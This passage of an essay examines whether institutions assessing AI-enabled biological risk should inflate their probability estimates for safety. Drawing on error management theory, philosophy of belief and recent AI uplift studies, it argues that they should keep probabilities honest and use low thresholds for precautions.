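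A similar defense applies to doctors who appear to ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a test. Real patients usually see a doctor because they have symptoms, so the rate of the disease in the whole population may be the wrong starting point. In an experiment, people made better use of an overall rate after drawing the cases blindly from an urn, which let them see that the selection was random. Boudry and colleagues note that psychologists still disagree about how much better conditions reduce these errors.

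These defenses work because they show that people had sensible reasons, given what they knew. Someone could defend a high estimate of biological risk in the same way, by showing that the assessor had relevant evidence her critics overlooked. The estimate would then not be an exaggeration.

### The "better safe than sorry" argument

Well before error management theory, philosophers used a similar argument to cast doubt on evolved beliefs. Stich was responding to the view, which he found in Dennett, that evolved creatures must be largely rational because natural selection favors ways of thinking that usually produce true beliefs, and such ways of thinking are rational.

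Stich replied by citing experiments by John Garcia, whose team gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavor, then made them ill with radiation. After one such illness, the rats avoided the flavor. Other laboratories found the same effect even when up to 12 hours passed between the meal and the radiation. Stich suspected that most illnesses among wild rats come from infections that food does not carry. If he was right, most of the flavors that rats learn to avoid are harmless. But natural selection could still favor the habit, because eating poison is much worse than missing a meal.

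The rats may have no belief about the food, only a low threshold for refusing it. Stich anticipated this objection and replied that selection could produce cautious habits of belief in the same way. That could happen under one of the constraints that make a distorted belief more useful than a low threshold. Even then, the argument would show only that a useful way of forming beliefs can be wrong most of the time. The philosopher Richard Feldman rejected some of Stich's other criticisms because he thought they relied on doubtful readings of psychological experiments, but he agreed that selection need not favor reliable ways of forming beliefs.

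Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, takes the name "better safe than sorry" from a 2001 article by Stephens on when true beliefs are advantageous. Nanay disagrees with Dennett's view that false beliefs are advantageous only in rare circumstances, and uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of reliability to explain why accuracy is not always favored. A creature has high "Cartesian" reliability if its beliefs are usually true, and high "Jamesian" reliability if it usually notices when something is true. If the impala believed at each alarm that a lion was present, its Jamesian reliability would be 84%, because it detects 84% of lions, but its Cartesian reliability would be only 5%.

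Improving one kind of reliability often makes the other worse, and Nanay argues that the best balance depends on the environment. A mouse that runs from every shadow does well where cats are common, but badly where food is scarce and running burns a lot of energy. High Jamesian reliability cannot justify a belief by itself, since someone who always believed a lion was nearby would have it just by never overlooking one. Nanay also thinks that natural selection favors accuracy about whatever guides an action directly. An animal reaching for an apple needs to judge its position, size and weight correctly, and a jumpy mouse needs to know which way to run.

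Roche and Sober show in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* that false beliefs can also be useful without a bias toward exaggeration. They compare a frog that cannot tell flies from metal pellets with one that tries to and sometimes fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each frog encounters 10 flies and 20 pellets, and that eating a fly gains one unit of fitness while eating a pellet loses two. The first frog believes only that each object is either a fly or a pellet, which is always true. It eats all 30 and loses 30 units overall. The second frog mistakes a fifth of the flies for pellets and a fifth of the pellets for flies, so it has six false beliefs. It eats eight flies and four pellets and breaks even.

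The second frog does better because it makes a useful distinction, and it would do even better if it made fewer mistakes. Roche and Sober find that when animals are judging the same question and true beliefs benefit them, an animal with lower rates of both errors does better. Their frogs' beliefs lead straight to action, without separate desires, and they refer to Stephens for the complications that arise when the two are separate. A creature with both could judge accurately how likely lions were and still be cautious because it strongly wanted to avoid them.

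### Can benefits justify a belief?

The benefits discussed so far have mostly gone to ancestors. A defender could argue that an exaggerated belief about danger is justified because it does good now. The classic argument of this kind is Pascal's wager. Pascal reasoned that believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose very little if he doesn't. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so a person should believe even if she thinks God's existence is unlikely.

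Pragmatist philosophers accept that a belief's benefits can be reasons to hold it. In an 1896 lecture, William James defended believing without sufficient evidence when a choice is important and unavoidable and the evidence cannot settle it. He also gave the example of a climber who must leap across a gap and is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. James warned that people who refuse to believe anything without proof will avoid many errors but also miss truths.

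James was answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of passengers. Clifford considered the shipowner guilty even if the ship arrived safely, because he had no right to be confident in it.

Modern evidentialists hold that only evidence can justify a belief. If someone offers a woman a million dollars to believe that the number of stars is even, she has an excellent reason to want that belief, and perhaps to try to acquire it through hypnosis. But the money gives her no reason to think that the number is even.

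In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) questioned whether either truth or ordinary ideas of justification should be the standard for judging ways of thinking. Someone who agreed with him might judge them by how well they serve what people value. But people value many things besides leaving descendants, so an evolutionary advantage would still not be a justification.

An evidentialist would reject the defense of an exaggerated risk estimate. A pragmatist could consider it, but would have to compare the exaggeration with its alternatives. In Pascal's wager, the reward depends on believing, but protection from an epidemic depends on precautions, which people can take without exaggerating the risk. William James's exception for questions that evidence cannot settle does not fit well either, because evidence does bear on how much help an AI system gives someone trying to make a pathogen.

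Pascal's calculation also requires an unbiased estimate of the odds. He multiplied the chance that God exists by the reward for believing, and did not treat the size of the reward as evidence for God's existence. He advised people who accepted his argument but still could not believe to act like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came. Someone who raised her estimate of the probability of an epidemic because it would kill many people, then multiplied that estimate by the number of deaths, would be counting the deaths twice.

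The best pragmatic case for exaggerating a danger is that people may ignore it if they think its probability is only 1%. If they would prepare only after coming to believe the probability was 20%, the false belief could save lives. That might be a reason to want people to believe it, but only if they can't act on a small probability, and it would give them no evidence that the probability is 20%.

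### High stakes and knowledge

Some philosophers think that people need more evidence to know something when being wrong would do more harm. This might seem to support exaggerating a serious danger. In a standard example from the philosopher Keith DeRose, a man sees long lines at his bank on a Friday afternoon and considers coming back the next day. He remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If little depends on depositing his check before Monday, he can say he knows the bank will be open. But if missing the deposit would have serious consequences, he may say he does not know and go in to ask.

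Fox discusses this example in connection with the harm of false positives. The man's false positive would be believing wrongly that the bank will be open, and he demands more evidence when that error would be worse. The higher stakes give him a reason to check, but they don't change the evidence he already has. If that evidence made him 95% confident that the bank would be open, he should still be 95% confident after learning how much depends on it.

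In their model of courtship, Haselton and Nettle suppose that 60% of men would stay with a woman and help raise a child, and that wrongly trusting a man does her six times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. She should then trust a man only if his behavior is at least four times as likely from someone who will stay as from someone who will leave, which means she should be at least 86% confident that he will stay. If his behavior is only twice as likely from a man who will stay, she should be 75% confident in him, so she should turn him down even though she believes he would probably stay.

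An assessor may think there is a 3% chance that an AI system would give serious help to someone making a pathogen. Because wrongly calling the system safe could be so harmful, she may decide that she does not know it is safe and that it needs more testing. Her credence in the danger is still 3%, because asking for more evidence is different from raising a probability. By the same reasoning, she would need more evidence to call the system dangerous if that claim would lead to harmful restrictions. Philosophers disagree about whether such value judgments belong in scientific reports.

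### Knowing that the alarm is set high

Someone who learns that her sense of danger is exaggerated has a reason to correct it. Boudry and colleagues say that a rational person should disregard her intuitions when she has good reason to think they mislead her. Their example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a roulette number is "due" because it hasn't come up for a while. Steven Pinker defended this reasoning because many natural events, such as spells of rain, do become more likely to end as time passes. Boudry and colleagues reply that a gambler in a casino has all the evidence he needs to see that roulette is different. Many experienced gamblers still feel that a number is due, but they don't bet on it.

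Someone who corrects for a biased sense of danger can still use it. Suppose an assessor discovers that her first impressions multiply the odds of danger by nine. When something seems 50% likely to be dangerous, the evidence supports odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. When it seems 90% likely, the evidence supports 50%. Her impressions therefore help her tell larger risks from smaller ones. Even at 10%, she should take a precaution if missing a real danger would be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

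Someone who holds a threat belief may not know how strong her bias is, or whether she has one. The experimental evidence that people inherit a tendency to exaggerate threats is weak, so if she adjusts for one, she could overcorrect and become complacent. She needs evidence about her own judgments, such as a record of how often her past warnings proved right. She also should not distrust all her beliefs just because her mind evolved. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued that if evolution is unguided, we have no reason to trust our minds. Boudry and Vlerick, in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, reply that true beliefs are generally better guides to the world than false ones.

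The assessor can correct her exaggerated estimate and keep the protection it gave her if she takes precautions at a lower probability. This answers a defender who might say that she should leave the estimate alone because correcting it would remove that protection. If she could not take precautions at a lower probability, she might be safer not knowing about her bias. That would be a reason not to tell her about the defense, because accepting that her 50% estimate is exaggerated for safety's sake means accepting that the evidence supports a lower one.

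## Do institutions that assess AI-enabled biological risk face the conditions that favor bias?

The defense of an exaggerated estimate compares people who assess AI-enabled biological risk to an impala that runs from a noise that might be a lion. Both may lose far more from a miss than from a false alarm, but the impala's policy also depends on other conditions. The impala has no time to check what made the noise, each run uses little energy, it hears thousands of similar noises, and natural selection has set its threshold for running over many generations. The comparison holds only to the extent that assessors work under similar conditions.

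### From animals to organizations

Johnson and colleagues write that the logic of error management applies to any decision under uncertainty, "whether by animals, humans, organizations, or machines", in which one kind of error is worse than the other. They think it can help with "recommending biases" as well as explaining them.

They also distinguish error management as an engineering principle, which the maker of a smoke alarm uses, from the evolved biases that rely on it. This distinction is missing from the defense. An institution can apply the engineering principle directly, which gives it a reason to choose a low threshold, just as the alarm's maker does without believing that anyone's kitchen is on fire.

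The public-policy precedents that Johnson and colleagues cite do little to support the defense of biased beliefs. They classify Tetlock's argument about hostile states as "narrative logic", and the environmental argument by Pacala and colleagues as an informal quantitative model. Pacala's group calls for more sensitive alarms, which supports a lower threshold rather than an overestimate of the threat. Tetlock does defend an overestimate, but in Johnson and colleagues' summary, the state that overestimates its rivals also arms itself, and its weapons, rather than the overestimate itself, deter an attack.

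No published work appears to apply error management theory to AI or biosecurity. In a 2025 article on bias in judgments about advanced AI, Davies and Roy-Stang treat biases as errors and propose remedies for them. They say that someone who keeps reading predictions of doom may overestimate the danger of AI, while someone who can recall no comparable catastrophe may underestimate the chance of an unprecedented one.

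### Time to investigate

Assessors can spend months on an experiment, unlike an impala, which may be eaten if it stops to investigate. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. Nobody knew how much such a model would help a novice with laboratory work.

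In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together simulate the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading language models of summer 2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

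The result should lower an assessor's estimate of how much the models helped, but only moderately. Suppose she had thought the models were equally likely to have doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks or to have made no difference. The observed split of the nine successes between the groups is about 2.4 times as likely if the models made no difference, so the probability she gives to a doubling should fall from 50% to about 30%. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

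After seeing the data, they also devised an analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. It suggests that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit. People with models also got further through the work, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

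Other evidence suggests that models help novices more than the laboratory trial found. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the conversations that participants in the laboratory trial had with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger effect, but this is untested. Hong and colleagues warn that their own results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

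Evidence of this quality takes a long time to produce. The trial began in June 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 before it ended, and the results came out in February 2026. Assessors therefore have to judge a new model before the best evidence about it exists. Their position is a little like the impala's, except that a company can delay a release to run more tests. A shortage of evidence also makes an estimate uncertain in both directions, which is no reason to raise it.

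### Acting before the evidence arrives

OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks, while the laboratory trial was still running. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it would treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that this model could do so and described the decision as precautionary. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI made the same decision about gpt-5-thinking, one of the GPT-5 models, in almost the same words.

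Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

In each case, uncertainty led a company to act. OpenAI did not say its model could probably help a novice cause severe harm, and it did not need to believe this to add safeguards. The companies' decisions are therefore examples of a low threshold for action, and they do not show that anyone overestimated the probability of harm.

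The label "High capability" sounds like a finding about the model, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, understood it as a precaution. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for choosing the classification without definitive evidence of risk. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) left out the article's qualification that the model only "might" raise the risk. The public can thus mistake a precaution for a probability judgment that nobody made.

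Anthropic's later practice separates the two more clearly. It uses one threshold, CB-1, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel ones. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2, but introduced protections for both anyway. If the report is right, Anthropic guarded against a level of danger that it did not believe the model had reached. According to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic concluded after human and automated testing that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2 either, because it could not replace the highly specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

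The same report argues that gaps in measurement push companies toward concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. That worry is fair if a company treats a threshold as uncrossed until a test proves otherwise. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling would miss it almost two times in three. The company could correct for this by keeping safeguards in place until its tests rule out the danger, which would shift the burden of proof without changing the estimate.

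### What precautions cost

The impala lost 1% as much by running as it stood to lose in an attack. The loss from a safeguard on an AI model depends on what the safeguard blocks and whom it affects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of one model, released in September. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic calls biology and cybersecurity "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm, so some of the tasks blocked in Fable 5.1 are bound to be legitimate.

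Mistaken refusals cause greater losses as models become more useful. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory problems in November 2026, as part of an effort to help biologists work faster. A biologist who wants help with a failed experiment loses more from a mistaken refusal if the model could have found the fault. The large benefit that Zhang and colleagues measured is available to honest students as well as to people with bad intentions.

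An example with invented numbers shows how these losses add up. Suppose that 10 million people ask a model about biology and that one in 100,000 of them is malicious. A filter that stops 95% of the malicious users and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 95 malicious users and block about 100,000 honest ones, or roughly 1,050 honest users for each malicious one. The filter may be well worth using, because most mistaken refusals are only a nuisance. But the company has to know roughly how rare malicious users are. If it thought they were ten times as common, it would expect to block only about 105 honest users for each malicious one, and it might impose restrictions that do more harm than good.

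False alarms can also reduce trust. An impala can run without anyone's cooperation, but a public warning protects people only if they heed it. If an agency's signals overlap as the lion and harmless noises did in the impala example, a cut-off of 1 lets it warn of 84% of real dangers. If 80% of people heed each warning, the agency protects the average person from 67% of real dangers. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 means the agency warns of 93% of real dangers, but it also issues warnings for 31% of harmless signals instead of 16%. If the extra false alarms cause the share of people who heed warnings to fall to 65%, the agency protects the average person from only 61% of real dangers.

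Those figures for trust are invented too, and it is an open question how quickly people would start ignoring warnings about AI and biology. The problem is more serious for published warnings than for safeguards, because a company can make its own model refuse a request without first persuading the public that the danger is real.

### How many encounters, and how stable?

The smoke-detector principle fits the filters inside an AI product quite well. A filter has to act quickly, it screens a vast number of requests, and a single mistaken refusal usually does little harm, so its designers can give it a low threshold. They can also add human review. When OpenAI's system flags a request for expert review, reviewers look at it more closely before anyone settles on a final response. The designers can then tolerate many false alarms at the first stage because reviewers will correct some of them.

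A company decides whether to release a model only a few times a year, and each decision affects everyone who uses the model. It therefore can't rely on a long series of similar decisions to average out its mistakes. A low threshold for alarm may still be right, but the expected losses in that decision have to justify it, because no history of similar decisions has shown which policy works best.

The conditions also change too quickly for a fixed bias to remain suitable. The models in the laboratory trial were out of date within about a year, and safeguards and potential attackers' skill with AI are also changing. An impala with a fixed multiplier of 99 did worse than one that ignored lions once the loss from running grew tenfold. An institution with a fixed habit of exaggeration would face the same problem as the losses from refusals grew, and it could underestimate the risk if models became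 dangerous faster than its habit allowed for.

### Who corrects the bias?

Assessors get almost none of the kind of feedback that natural selection used to tune the impala's cut-off. No known epidemic has resulted from an AI system's help. If a company adds a safeguard and nothing happens, it can't tell whether the safeguard prevented an attack or nobody was planning one.

Waiting for more outcomes would not help much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability that human action, accidental or deliberate, would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. If that were the true risk every year, the chance of ten years without such an outbreak would be 97%. If the true risk were ten times as high, that chance would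 still be 74%. More than a century would have to pass without such an outbreak before the record favored the lower figure by 20 to 1.

Assessors can get quicker feedback by predicting the results of experiments. The same people had forecast the outcome of the laboratory trial. They included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecast of the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks.

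| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts suggest an explanation for these errors other than exaggerated fear. The virologists mainly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner. They expected far too many novices to succeed even without AI, and they expected the models to raise the success rate by only a third. The superforecasters were much closer to the actual rates but expected the models to double the chance of success. A general tendency to exaggerate threats would not explain why the two groups erred so differently, though each group was small and the differences between them are uncertain.

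The forecasters then learned the results, and 65 of them answered the survey again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Unlike OpenAI's lack of evidence, which had changed an action, these results changed a stated probability. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with models and 5% of those without them succeeded, their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

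Institutions also face pressures that could create a bias without making it useful. Johnson and colleagues say that systems for managing errors differ only in what is selected and how, but that difference is important here. A company that refuses too many questions may soon lose customers, while most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on other people, so competition could favor too few alarms. A government agency might lean the other way if the public would blame it for an epidemic but never notice the research its rules had prevented. In both cases, the bias would not match the losses to society as a whole.

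### Bias in groups

Assessors also learn from one another, which changes how much bias is useful. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* simulated this in groups of up to 50. Each individual first gathered its own evidence about whether there was a danger, then could decide at once or wait to see what others chose. In some runs, a miss did four times as much harm as a false alarm. The individuals that did best passed on their traits, including any initial leaning toward alarm, over 1,000 generations.

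Individuals in every kind of group evolved to copy the first to decide. This worked because those with the strongest evidence tended to decide first and were usually right. But it made large groups very sensitive to bias. If everybody was slightly biased toward raising the alarm, a few early mistakes could lead the rest of the group to follow. This is another reason almost no bias evolved in large cooperative groups, whose members shared their gains and losses equally.

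When each individual instead gained or lost only from its own choice, a stronger bias evolved. A bias toward alarm protected an individual from missing a real threat, but made its choice a poorer guide for everyone else. In large groups, these competitive individuals did worse on average than cooperative ones.

The researchers ran no experiment with human participants, and their model is much simpler than the real problem. Danger was present half the time in the main simulations, whereas a biological catastrophe is rare, and an epidemic may do far more than four times the harm of a false alarm. The first company to classify a new AI model doesn't necessarily have the best evidence, since it may just be the first to launch one.

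Still, assessors who read one another's reports could set off a similar cascade. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% risk. One assessor doubles the odds to be safe, a second starts from that result and doubles them again, and a third does the same. The estimate is now about 7.5%, although nobody has found new evidence. If all three had instead reported 1% and recommended the precautions they thought a 1% risk justified, the later assessors would have had no earlier adjustments to correct for.

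Forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together between Parry and colleagues' two surveys. By the second survey, the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, so they may have been learning from the evidence, copying one another, or both. Showing some forecasters only the results, and others both the results and the forecasts, would help separate the two effects.

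## Does explicit decision analysis make the bias unnecessary?

An assessor who doubles the odds of danger to be safe combines how likely the danger is and how bad it would be to miss it into one number. An institution can keep these judgments separate because it can write both down and spend weeks on a decision. McKay and Efferson hold that, all else equal, "we cannot do better than Bayesian beliefs in deliberative contexts".

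### From an estimate to a decision

Decision analysis keeps the probability of harm separate from the losses. The assessor first estimates the probability from the evidence alone. She then states the losses, including those that precautions would cause, and computes a threshold for each possible action. Next, she varies the inputs she is unsure of to see whether the best decision changes. Finally, she calculates the value of getting better evidence.

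The numbers in this example are invented. A company is about to release a model, and its assessor has a credence of 0.5% that someone will use it within a year in an attack that does $100 billion of harm. The company can take any of three precautions. Each would stop a different set of attacks, so taking one does not change the value of the others. A precaution's threshold is the loss it causes divided by the harm it would prevent if an attack were coming.

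| Action | Loss it causes | Harm it would prevent | Threshold | Average result at 0.5% | Apparent result at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguard | $40 million | $40 billion | 0.1% | +$160 million | +$3.6 billion |
| Delayed release | $300 million | $30 billion | 1% | −$150 million | +$2.4 billion |
| Withdrawal from legitimate biology users | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% | −$900 million | +$0.8 billion |

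Only the safeguard is worth taking. But if the assessor multiplies the odds by 20 because a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, she reports 9.1%, which is above all three thresholds. The company then takes all three precautions and loses an average of $890 million, more than if it had taken none.

She counted the asymmetry twice, like the impala that both inflated the odds of a lion and used a low threshold. In effect, she lowered the threshold for withdrawal from 5% to about 0.26%. A smaller multiplier would not have helped either, because the safeguard was already worth taking without any exaggeration, and little more than doubling the odds would have been enough to trigger the delay.

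The assessor can also calculate how much further evidence is worth. Suppose her 0.5% risk estimate averages two possibilities: a one-in-six chance that the model gives attackers substantial help, which would make the risk 2.5%, and a five-in-six chance that it doesn't, which would make the risk 0.1%. If she could use a test to find out which is true before the release, the company would delay only in the first case, where delay gains an average of $450 million. The test is therefore worth up to a sixth of that, or $75 million. A test that detected substantial help only 36% of the time, and never raised a false alarm, would be worth $27 million.

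If she multiplied the odds by 20, the two possible risks would become about 34% and 2%. Both are above the threshold for delay, so the test would appear irrelevant to her decision.

### One alarm for many listeners

A published estimate reaches people whose losses differ from the assessor's. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study a similar problem in animals that listen to other species' alarm calls. The caller flees and calls when its evidence of a predator passes a cut-off, and natural selection fits that cut-off to the caller's own losses. A listener therefore gets too many false alarms if it is less vulnerable than the caller, and too many misses if it is more vulnerable.

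Their equation for the best cut-off shows how poorly one species' alarm calls can suit another. Suppose a predator is present on 200 of 1,000 occasions, and evidence from predators and from harmless animals overlaps as it did in the impala example. For the caller, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At its best cut-off, it makes 186 correct calls and 235 false ones. A larger species faces the same predators, but for it a miss is no worse than a needless flight. It would make about 250 errors by fleeing at every call and 200 by ignoring the calls, so with no other information it should ignore them.

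One result in the defense's favor is that a listener as vulnerable as the caller does better with biased calls than with the most accurate ones. Here, the cut-off with the fewest errors would leave 76 misses and 36 false alarms, while the caller's biased cut-off leaves 14 misses and 235 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm for the listener too, the biased calls cut its losses by about half.

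But the listener in this model gets only a call or silence, so someone else has to choose its cut-off. An assessor can give her readers the probability itself, and each can compare it with their own threshold. Even animals benefit from more specific warnings. Hornbills respond when monkeys call about crowned eagles, which also prey on hornbills, but not when monkeys call about leopards, which rarely threaten the birds. An AI company, a hospital and a research funder could all use an honest estimate of 0.5%, while an exaggeration that suited one of them would mislead the others.

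### Can anyone state the probability?

A defender of the bias could reply that the example assumes a probability of 0.5%, but nobody knows the real figure, and finding it is the hard part. Attempts to estimate it give this reply some support.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to convert AI test results into a probability of harm from one danger, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. His model multiplies six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, how often an attempt would go unstopped, how many people would try in a year, how likely a release is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He put the current chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year.

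He then imagined a future AI system that passed two tests: it raised the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus by ten percentage points in a controlled trial, and it helped people produce satisfactory attack plans. The number of people able to make a virus would rise about elevenfold, and the annual chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, to roughly 1%. His estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he valued the difference at about $100 billion.

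Righetti acknowledges the uncertainty, giving a 90% range of 0.15% to about 13% for the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is reasonably close to his result, but they had read his draft before they answered. Some of the reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

The number of people who would attempt an attack is especially hard to estimate. Public records include about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. He thinks governments with private information may be better able to narrow the estimate, so the model at least shows them what is worth finding out.

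Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, went further and concluded that a usable threshold for biology isn't yet possible. They wanted one minimum standard for all the leading AI companies, based on expected harm, calculated as the number of attempted attacks a year, times the chance that one succeeds, times the harm it does. They could anchor rough figures for cyberattacks to data on past incidents, but they had no such record of attempts, successes or harm for sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can check a model's output against what happened. They recommended measuring how much AI helps with the practical stages of an attack, where the main obstacles are skill and materials rather than information.

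Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also said that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill make AI's contribution hard to measure. But many were confident that people can meaningfully reduce risk today.

These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but they apply at least as strongly to an exaggerated one. If an assessor cannot tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 2.5%, multiplying her guess by 20 does not reduce her uncertainty. Exaggeration also compounds in such models. Someone who raised each of Righetti's six quantities by half, to be safe, would multiply the expected deaths by more than 11.

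A better objection is that some institutions could state probabilities and don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on expressing the risk it would tolerate as a probability and a severity. The developer's threshold for biology was a model that gives "expert-level guidance" making bioweapons more accessible or more severe, and it included no numbers. An institution like this has not yet done the analysis that would make a bias unnecessary. But exaggerating a probability would not help it, because its rule doesn't use one.

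### Caution without a distorted estimate

People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the right model. They can still be cautious without exaggerating the risk. Suppose the assessor in the example knows that the risk is either 0.1% or 2.5%, but not which is more likely. She can calculate the average result of each action at each risk level.

| Action | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 2.5% |
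|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguard | $0 | +$960 million |
| Delayed release | −$270 million | +$450 million |
| Withdrawal from legitimate biology users | −$980 million | −$500 million |

The safeguard never loses on average and the withdrawal always does, so she can decide on both without knowing the probability, but the value of the delay depends on it. Under a rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, she would find the most she could regret under each choice and pick the choice where that figure is smaller. If she delays and the risk turns out to be 0.1%, she has lost $270 million. If she doesn't delay and the risk is 2.5%, she has given up $450 million. By this rule she should delay.

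That is more cautious than the decision based on 0.5%, which was not to delay. But she has stated both possibilities honestly, and the rule still rules out the withdrawal that her inflated report would have led to. The rule's weakness is that its result depends on the ends of the range. If she exaggerated the top figure, raising it from 2.5% to 10% without evidence, the rule would lead to withdrawal too.

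Righetti's results can support a decision in the same way. He estimates the extra harm in his AI scenario at between $10 billion and $1 trillion a year. A safeguard that prevented a tenth of that harm would save at least $1 billion a year. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, a company whose model had passed his two tests could adopt it without a more precise estimate of the harm.

Analysts can also draw the uncertain inputs at random many times and count how often each option comes out best. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) did this for cybersecurity, comparing the release of a model to everyone with early release to defenders only. For each new generation of models, it used 150 sets of inputs, and early release to defenders was best in 80% to 95% of them. Such a result is reassuring only if the inputs cover the range of values critics consider plausible.

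Anterola and colleagues would build caution into the rule that triggers stricter measures. Under their proposed rule for biology, those measures would apply if AI multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a set amount, perhaps two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. A model would then trigger them even if the analysts thought it had only slightly more than a 10% chance of exceeding that amount. They say the estimates needed to apply this rule do not exist yet. Once those estimates exist, the experts who supply them can give their real opinions, because the 90th percentile already provides the margin for safety.

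### Officials who round down

Defenders of the bias can also argue for exaggeration on pragmatic grounds, because people may ignore a danger they think is improbable. On this view, an assessor who inflates a 0.5% risk is only correcting for officials who would round it down to zero.

Overstating the risk could work if an official's threshold for acting is stuck too high, like the impala's. Suppose he ignores any risk below 1% and otherwise follows the numbers. If the assessor reports 0.5%, or anything else under 1%, he forgoes the safeguard, which would gain the company $160 million on average. If she reports just over 1%, he adopts the safeguard but also delays the release, and the company ends up only $10 million ahead. If she reports 9.1%, the company loses $890 million, which is far worse than if he had treated the risk as zero.

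To exaggerate by the right amount, she would need to know where he rounds, what each option would cost and who else will read the report. If she knew all that, she could just recommend the safeguard. She could write that it costs $40 million and prevents an average of $200 million of harm, without giving the small percentage he might ignore.

She can also choose an accurate description that is harder to dismiss. A constant risk of one in 200 a year comes to about one in 20 over a decade. In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people viewed seatbelts more favorably after considering the same risk over a lifetime of driving instead of a single trip. Officials who know they tend to neglect small risks can also agree in advance on a rule, such as adopting the safeguard whenever the estimate is above 0.1%.

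If none of this worked, and one official would respond only to an inflated number, the assessor would face a conflict between honesty and safety. Exaggerating might do good in that case, but the institution would still have no reason to believe the higher figure.

### Can scientists leave values out?

Decision analysis assumes that someone can estimate a probability without first deciding how bad each error would be. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should require more confidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

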